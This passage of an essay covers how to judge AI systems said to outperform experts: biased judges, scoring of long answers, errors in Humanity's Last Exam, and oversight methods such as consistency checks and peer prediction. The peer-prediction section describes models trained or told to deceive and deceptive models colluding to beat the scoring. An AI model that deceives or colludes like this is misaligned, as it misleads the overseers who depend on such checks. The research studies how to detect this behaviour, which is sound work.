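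In the main part of Bao and colleagues' study, scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. Language models proposed hypotheses based on the questions in recent scientific papers, and 6,749 of the papers' authors rated them. The preference for similar ideas remained after the analysis took into account how novel, feasible and likely to be true the scientists had rated each idea.

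This could be vanity or good judgement. The scientists had already done the research, so they had evidence for their own hypotheses and good reason to think that similar ones were true. Either way, a system could get high ratings by telling experts what they already believe. Such ratings would be a poor way to find reasoning better than the experts' own, because an idea that went beyond theirs would look less familiar and might score lower.

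### Length, confidence and automated judges

The clearest evidence that length affects judgements comes from an experiment with a language model as the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the same questions normally, briefly and at length, and a GPT-4 judge compare the answers with the normal ones. The long answers won 64.3% of the time and the brief ones only 22.9%. The model had the same knowledge throughout, although a longer answer can include more useful detail. Statistically adjusting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

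People are vulnerable to confident wording too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that crowd workers were more likely to overlook factual errors in the assertive ones.

Expert markers with a checklist may be less swayed by an answer's length. In EuroExec, the correlation between length and score was 0.09 for general quality and 0.11 for the checklist, so length accounted for only about 1% of the variance in scores. But Arnal and colleagues did not deliberately vary length. The overall correlation could still be small if some markers gave longer answers undeserved credit and others marked them down.

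Using a language model as the judge avoids the effects of human mood but adds other problems. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4-Pro mark the same answers. It agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, but it exaggerated the differences, giving the best model 4.54 instead of the experts' 4.14 and the worst 2.72 instead of 3.04. They attribute the higher agreement to this exaggeration, but that seems doubtful because their measure of agreement depends on the order of the answers, and spreading scores further apart changes the order only where there were ties. More likely, the model marked more consistently than a single person does.

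Automated judges did much worse on scientific ideas. Bao and colleagues used three to rate the hypotheses, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score slightly above the middle of the scale. Agreement with experts on business memos therefore doesn't show that a model can judge expert reasoning in general.

### Separating reasoning from presentation

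The emergency room experiment separated reasoning from style by putting every answer in the same format. This is easy with a list of diseases but harder with an argument, because whoever rewrites the argument may repair a weak step or lose an important qualification. A second expert would have to compare each rewrite with the original and reject any that changed the meaning.

In a more informative experiment, researchers would take sound arguments and arguments with known flaws, such as flaws they had inserted themselves, and write each in a plain and a polished version. Suppose experts who each saw only one version gave these average ratings out of ten.

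| Argument | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Flawed | 4.5 | 6.5 |

In this hypothetical result, polish adds one point to a sound argument and two to a flawed one. The experts can recognise better reasoning, since they prefer the sound argument in both styles. But they also prefer a polished, flawed argument to a plain, sound one, so they could prefer a model that writes better than its human competitors but reasons worse. If polish added only a few tenths of a point, a large preference for the model would be hard to attribute to style.

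Evaluators shouldn't always remove presentation. A patient needs an explanation she can follow, and a memo nobody understands is bad even if its reasoning is perfect. The experiment is useful for testing claims that a model *reasons* better, rather than claims that its answers are more useful.

Following outcomes avoids the problem of style altogether, because an infection doesn't respond to good prose. But it takes a lot of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about

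7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² = 10,800

patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 in each group. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences.

Business decisions are even harder to check afterwards, because the supermarket chain can't both enter Italy and stay out to compare the profits. But a memo can contain checkable forecasts, such as the first year's revenue from a trial of 40 stores. If one adviser's forecasts are more accurate over many memos, that is evidence of better reasoning about the facts, even when experts can't agree on which memo they prefer.

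## Factual breadth and factual accuracy

A language model can answer questions about Byzantine coins, beetle anatomy and Brazilian tax law, which nobody can do from memory. One objection to calling this superhuman is that databases already held more facts than any person by the early 1970s, and few people would describe a telephone directory that way.

People usually reply that a database only returns what is stored in it, while a language model selects, combines and explains facts. Suppose someone wants to know whether Mozart ever met anyone who had known Johann Sebastian Bach. A database of composers may contain the relevant facts, but they would have to work out which ones to look up. With a model, they can ask the question directly and learn that Mozart, at eight, met Bach's son Johann Christian in London.

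This makes the claim more interesting but harder to prove. A database without the right entry returns nothing, whereas a model may return a plausible but made-up name and date. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Models easily beat one person's memory. Someone with a search engine could answer the question about Mozart in a few minutes, so the model's advantage over that person is mostly speed. Specialists who pool their knowledge are much harder to beat, because a musicologist can answer the question about Mozart and a tax lawyer can answer the one about Brazil.

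### Scoring a long answer without a key

Nobody can write a complete answer key for a request like "Tell me about the Hendra virus". *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced a program for scoring such answers called SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense by itself. "He directed the film" becomes "Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*".
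3. It removes claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It searches Google for each remaining claim, five times by default, and rates the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

The share of supported claims is the answer's *precision*. A model could get 100% by stating one safe fact, so the score also has to reward completeness. But as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out, it is usually impossible to list everything an ideal answer should include. Researchers instead choose a number *K*, the number of supported claims they think a reader wants. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then

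P = *S* / (*S* + *N*),

R = min(*S* / *K*, 1),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. The score is zero if no claim is supported. Recall stops rising once the answer has *K* supported claims, so further facts don't help.

The table compares a short answer without errors and a long one with ten.

| Answer | Supported | Not supported | Precision | F1@K if *K* = 10 | F1@K if *K* = 40 |
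|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Long | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The long answer scores higher than the faultless one whenever *K* is 13 or more. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, so a concise answer's score falls if the other models become wordier. The formula also treats all claims as equally important, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date.

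*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a different measure of recall. A program retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of facts from them, and checks how many of those facts the answer covers. A model can no longer raise its recall by adding true but irrelevant details, but the score depends on which documents the program finds.

Precision also depends on how a program splits the answer into claims. From a statement about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number". Trivial claims like these are nearly always true, so they raise precision without making the answer more useful. When Song and colleagues asked three people to compare SAFE's lists of claims with those from their own program, the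 raters preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

A claim marked "not supported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and didn't settle the other 42%. A specialist who wrote about her own unpublished experiments would therefore lose marks for true statements, and so would a system that stated facts nobody had put online.

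### A "superhuman" fact-checker

Wei and colleagues also claimed that SAFE itself was superhuman at rating facts. VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE was right and the workers wrong on 0.28 × 0.76 = 21% of all claims, while the workers were right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%. This makes SAFE clearly more accurate than these workers, and it was also about 20 times cheaper.

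Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that "superhuman" seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a real fact-checker. He compared it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. ForkLog quotes more of his post, which shows that he had read the paper only quickly and couldn't find out much about the workers. But in a later version of the paper's abstract, the researchers claim only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced annotators, which is the comparison they had made.

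The workers' instructions may matter more than their pay. The workers had rated the claims for an earlier study of computer-written biographies, using only preselected Wikipedia pages. SAFE could search the web. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. A worker limited to that page should have marked the claim as unsupported, and would have been counted as wrong in the comparison with SAFE despite following the instructions.

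Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, made a fairer comparison. They gave three annotators full access to the internet and had them check 786 claims from the same kind of biography. SAFE agreed with the majority of the three on 84.5% of the claims. The annotators' own agreement, on a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.77. If each claim could only be supported or unsupported, chance agreement is at least 50%, so two annotators must have agreed on at least

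0.5 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 88%

of the claims. SAFE therefore seems to have agreed with people a little less than they agreed with each other.

This removes most of the evidence that SAFE was better than the annotators, but it doesn't prove that SAFE was worse, because any mistake that most of the annotators made would count against SAFE. Zhao and colleagues' own program, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only if it finds no support there, agreed with the majority on 89.3% of the claims, about as often as one would expect another person to. Testing whether any such program is superhuman would require professional fact-checkers with the same access to the web, and a separate group of experts to settle the disagreements.

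### Why longer answers are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues used their program to test how the length of a response affects its accuracy. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were supported in the 100-word versions, 92.2% in the 200-word versions and 90.5% in the 500-word versions. For other subjects, such as viruses, the figure fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

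These averages hide how much weaker the additional material is. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short one, the other 400 words have a precision of

(5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4 = 89.5%.

The error rate in the additional text is then 10.5%, nearly twice the 5.5% in the short version.

One possible explanation is that early mistakes cause later ones. To test this, the researchers planted errors in the first sentence of each biography and had the model write the rest. In one biography, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The rest of the text was about as accurate as before, with 91.2% of claims supported compared with 90.8%.

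The researchers concluded that GPT-4o was running out of facts it knew well and had to use ones it was less sure of. Its accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models should do better at every length. But the pattern suggests that a model's knowledge is strongest across many topics and weakest in the details of any one, where a specialist's is strongest. For example, a biographer who has spent ten years studying Harrison Ford could write more than 500 words about him without running out of reliable facts.

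### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of knowledge across many specialist fields is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). One question is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird, and another requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 as medieval scholars pronounced it. Not every question tests factual knowledge. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*).

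Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) rose quickly. When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38.3%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the record on February 12, 2026 was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think. Developers have released stronger models since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test, and the company uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

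Phan and colleagues don't report a score for any human test-taker. Live Science says experts score around 90% in their own fields, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, it isn't a human score for the whole exam, because no one is an expert in all of its subjects.

Consider a biblical scholar whose field makes up 2% of the exam. Suppose she gets 90% of those questions right and has to guess the rest. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing earns at most 0.24 × 0.2 = 4.8%. Her total is about

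0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 4.8 = 6.5%.

A model that scores 48% answers far more of the exam correctly than a specialist in one subject does. If the model does equally well in every subject, the specialist is still nearly twice as likely to answer a question in her own subject correctly.

Pooling the specialists gives a very different baseline. Together they would get nearly full marks, because whoever wrote each question should know its answer, barring mistakes. But the exam exaggerates their lead over models, as EuroExec did, because the organisers generally accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong. An exam made from questions that specialists had failed could put the models ahead.

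### Wrong answers in the exam's key

Like ImageNet-Hard, an exam made from questions that models fail will accumulate wrong answers in its answer key. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, of which about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose only 2% of the attempts, or 1,400, had a wrong answer in the key. The models would "fail" nearly all of these, however easy they were, so mistakes would make up about 11% of the 13,000 questions that went on to review. The reviewers were unlikely to catch them all, because they didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions also gave contributors a reason to stump the models.

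In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with its own AI system and outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only made a few atoms of this element, that it would probably be a solid, and that some chemists don't think it is a noble gas.

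The organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disputed roughly 18% of the answers. Their estimate for the whole exam was 15.4%. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could defend the answer. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% would have risen to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source that the others didn't, such as a paper several decades old, so a single careful specialist is not a perfectly reliable standard either.

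Phan and colleagues add that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, so other people may not be able to confirm them in the literature. This is a reasonable defence, and a test of knowledge beyond the internet needs some questions like these. But it also means nobody else can easily tell such an answer from a mistake.

The largest check so far is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. They judged 668 of the 2,500 questions to be sound, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many corrections affected only an answer's explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

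Correcting the exam raised the models' scores by 8 to 12 percentage points. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, the average score for seven models rose from 14% to 48%. The two increases imply that these questions make up about a quarter of the exam.

The models also did better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on them and 43.3% overall. Some easy questions may have got into the exam only because their answer keys were wrong, which would explain the difference. However, Zhai and colleagues also used language models to help find errors and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more willing to accept an answer that several models agreed on, which would also have raised the scores. There is no sign that the corrections favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points,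 less than most of the others.

### Confidence and abstention

A model's reliability depends on how many facts it knows and on whether people can tell when to trust it. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam must state their confidence in each answer. A model is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. The *calibration error* is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points. Zhai and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration error on the corrected exam.

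| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.2% | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29.0% | 63 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but their confidence was not equally informative. Gemini's calibration error equals that of a model that is right 48% of the time but always reports 97% confidence. Claude's equals that of a model with the same accuracy that always reports 79%, which is still far too high.

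These models were better calibrated than those of early 2025, whose calibration errors on the original exam ranged from 73 to 89. Mistakes in the answer key had caused part of the apparent overconfidence, since a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error on those questions fell from 63 to 28.

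Overconfidence matters because the exam gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Wrong answers and blanks both score zero, so guessing can only raise a score. If the exam deducted one mark for each wrong answer, all seven models would score below zero by answering every question, because they got more than half of them wrong. They would do worse than someone who answered "I don't know" to all 2,500 questions. A well-calibrated model could avoid a negative score by answering only when it was more than 50% sure, but a model whose stated confidence was always 97% would answer every question.

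Specialists are used to saying they would have to check. Suppose a marine biologist and a model each get 100 questions about marine biology.

| | Right | Wrong | "I'd have to check" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs one mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine biologist | 55 | 3 | 42 | 55 | 52 |
| Model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |

The model answers more questions correctly than the biologist, even in her field, but she scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a seventh of a mark. A pub quiz team should choose the model, since pub quizzes don't penalize wrong guesses. A fisheries department setting a catch limit should ask the biologist, because 95% of the answers she gives are right, compared with 60% of the model's.

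These numbers are imaginary, and a real comparison would have to give both sides the same option to abstain. It should also repeat the questions in different words, because a model that is right once may be wrong the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and closely related version of a task.

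Even a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Most of the mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' test involved reading pictures, so the result is weak evidence about factual knowledge. The same method would work for testing facts. A pharmacist and a model could each answer four differently worded versions of a question about a drug interaction, on different days, and get credit only if all four answers were right.

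## Evaluating a system that its judges cannot match

Someone has to know the right answer to grade a pharmacist and a model on four versions of a question about a drug interaction, but people who know no pharmacology can still check the answers for contradictions. If the model's answers on two different days disagree about whether two medicines are safe together, at least one is wrong.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise systems whose work they can't check unaided. Unaided judges can't tell systems apart once the systems are far enough beyond the judges' own ability, so each method gives judges an easier task than identifying the right answer, such as spotting a contradiction or ruling out one wrong option.

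### Contradictions that anyone can spot

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general test. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the system's answers are related the same way.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, but these add up to 115%, so the two errors total at least 15 points and at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. Checking the sum doesn't show which one, and it can't show that a forecaster is right. Someone who says 60% and 40% passes the check even if the bill has almost no chance, and so does someone who answers 50% to every question.

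Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't tell whether a particular rating is right, but even a beginner knows that some positions must have the same rating. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making it can't change who is winning.

| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
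|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move Leela recommended, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

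These results show that a superhuman system can contradict itself, so a failed check isn't evidence that a system is worse than people. A grandmaster might well contradict herself more often than Leela, but Fluri and colleagues didn't test people.

They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events and records years ahead. The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

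| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall, and similar rules | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two ways of calculating the chance that two events both happen agree (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worst partly because of how the researchers measured it. They took the square root of the difference between the two calculations, so a difference of four percentage points counted as 0.2. For an event and its opposite, the total had to be off by 20 points to reach the same score, so the forecaster with 60% and 55% would have passed.

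In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. It also judged versions of each case in which the suspect had a better or worse criminal record. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. This inconsistency reveals a mistake even if nobody knows the right bail decision.

Contradictions would be more useful if they also showed how accurate a system is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether they do, using questions whose outcomes were already known. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In a simple version, the forecaster that gave 60% and 55% would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 55 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails. The gambler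 sells both tickets for a total of $1.15 and pays out one dollar whether the bill passes or fails, keeping 15 cents.

More consistent models tended to make better forecasts. The most informative rule was that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Inconsistency on this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error in one set of questions and 0.71 in another. But the rule about an event and its opposite had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so in the second set, models that broke it more tended to forecast better.

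Part of the relationship exists because stronger models generally do better across tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. The best consistency rules therefore seem to provide extra information, although the study covered only a small selection of models.

Consistency stopped being a reliable sign of accuracy when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to follow particular consistency rules. The forecasts followed those rules better, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the model broke the rule about opposites only 2.9% of the time, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. Training a model to pass particular checks may therefore make those checks useless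 as a measure of accuracy.

Consistency checks are harder to apply to writing, because two different translations of a sentence can both be good. These checks are better suited to systems that state facts or give grades. A model that grades essays, for example, should give an essay the same grade when only the student's name changes.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction* comes from research on how to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. The score depends on how much one answer helps the weak model predict another:

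score = log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer).

Suppose the weak model gives the second answer a probability of 10%, then raises it to 40% after reading the first answer. The first answer scores log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. A misleading first answer that lowered the probability to 5% would score log(0.05 / 0.10) = −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up each answer's scores.

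The weak model never has to decide which answer is right. The idea is that an informative answer helps predict a less informed one. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who can't solve it has much less basis for predicting the correct solution.

The mathematical argument for honesty needs stronger assumptions. If all the models start with the same expectations about which answers are likely, a model cannot expect to gain by lying when the others answer honestly. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when expectations differ, provided there are enough models and they come from the same varied population. Neither proof covers models that coordinate their lies.

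The researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters.

Another experiment tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from those of models instructed to deceive. LLM judges, which rated the answers directly, did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap grew, including when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the weak model. Qiu and colleagues compare the weak model to a juror who has to rely on a witness, whose honesty matters more the less the juror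 knows.

Detecting deliberate deception is not the same as detecting mistakes, so this is easy to overstate. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with whether individual answers were correct, the correlation was 0.19 with the best weak model and −0.16 with one that had 7 billion parameters. An ordinary LLM judge of that size reached 0.24. They attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, but this explains only part of them. If half the answers were right, a normally distributed score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

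The results also varied by subject. Across mathematical topics, average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. The method worked best in mathematics, where people can often check answers anyway. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the weak model by trying several on questions with known answers, but a model that works well on a few mathematics problems may not work well on essays.

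The method can also fail when models collude. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. A smaller weak model did better with two deceptive models and gave mixed results with three.

The method could also give misleading scores without any deception by the models. If most models interpret "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" in the usual way, an answer with only that reading will help predict the other answers. An answer with only the literal reading will score worse, even though it follows the grammar more closely.

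### When models make the same mistakes

How often this happens depends on whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

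Some of these shared errors may be correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small test, where all four models chose D on a question whose official answer was B. It lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and biases from training as possible explanations for the pattern.

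Shared errors weaken a majority vote among models, just as they do among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombia's legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of the questions.

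At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key, nobody could tell which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This evidence needs more caution because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus what happened. If three sensible forecasters all give an outsider a 10% chance of winning an election and the outsider wins, all three have the same large error, although none of them has necessarily made a mistake. The errors of even excellent forecasters would therefore show some correlation.

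Choosing a judge from a different company seems to do little to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points on the test with 71 models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that LLM judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

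An LLM judge that shares a system's mistakes will mark them as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

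Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. This happens because a judge that relies on its own answers can't credit a stronger model for correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong. An LLM judge can therefore have the same limitation as a human one, so using one doesn't remove the need for a better standard.

Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is correct when the models are rarely wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families and found no case among 530 mathematics problems where all four were wrong, and only 6 among 198 difficult science questions. Some of those six may not be real mistakes. In one, the models gave the energy released by a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Agreement is therefore good evidence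 in mathematics, but it is harder to interpret for a poem or a legal strategy, where nobody has a similar record of how often unanimous models are wrong.

### Specialists who can only say no

Human experts can provide more independent evidence, even when none of them knows the answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be confident that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

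Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, one of which is correct, and a different specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether her answer is correct. If she says yes, they know the right answer and can mark the system normally. If she says no, they know only that her answer is wrong.

The questions where she says no are enough to estimate the system's accuracy, *A*. The system is wrong with probability 1 − *A*, and in that case it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. Because the organisers picked the specialist at random, the option she ruled out is equally likely to be any of those *K* − 1. The rate *r* at which the system picks the ruled-out option is therefore

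*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1),

and rearranging gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*.

If one of the four options on each question has been ruled out, a system that picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%, and nobody needs to know the correct answer to any question to make this estimate.

However, each judgement contains less information than a correct answer would. According to Yin and colleagues' formula, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* of these judgements, or about 3.4 for the system above. An estimate from 1,000 ruled-out options would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 2.2 points for 1,000 correct answers. With ten options instead of four, the specialists would need to make more than ten judgements to match each ordinary label.

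The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the most obviously absurd one. A competent system would never choose it, so *r* would be zero and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% however many mistakes the system made.

The specialists' "no" also has to be reliable. Suppose that 2% of the time they rule out the correct answer, and that the system is still right 85% of the time on those questions. The system then picks the ruled-out option at a rate of

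0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.066,

and its estimated accuracy falls to 80.2%. A small number of mistakes by the specialists therefore costs the system nearly five points.

Those mistakes are most likely on the questions that matter most for a claim of superhuman ability. Although the method can combine the knowledge of many specialists, it provides no way to recognise knowledge that none of them has. In Manheim's example of a cancer that no doctor can see, the oncologist would confidently rule cancer out and the system would lose credit.

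Yin and colleagues tried the method on existing language-model tests and on questions from finance and medicine, and report that it let them evaluate models without the full answer key. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of options and one correct answer. Diagnosis can sometimes take this form, but choosing the best opening sentence can't unless people have already agreed on what makes the others wrong.

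### Rules for a single sentence

A translation has no fixed list of options, but people can often say in advance what a good one must avoid. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark on this idea. Contributors had submitted 3,456 items in 109 languages by September 2026. Each item includes a human translation and one or more *verification rules*, which describe specific mistakes the translation must not contain.

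One English sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, since they hold a men's record, but the usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", refers to a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. The rule for this item is that a translation shouldn't use "sestra" or a similar word. The human translator used "zdravotníci", which can refer to men.

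The rule makes judging much easier than translating. Without the rule, a judge who read the English sentence too quickly might have accepted "sestry", the plural, for the same reason the models wrote it. With it, she only has to check for one word. In practice, a language model does the checking, and a translation passes only if it satisfies every rule for its item.

The table shows results for 911 of the hardest text items. In the second column, Gemma 4 checked the rules, and in the third it gave an overall rating without them. In the last two columns, people rated a smaller sample, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

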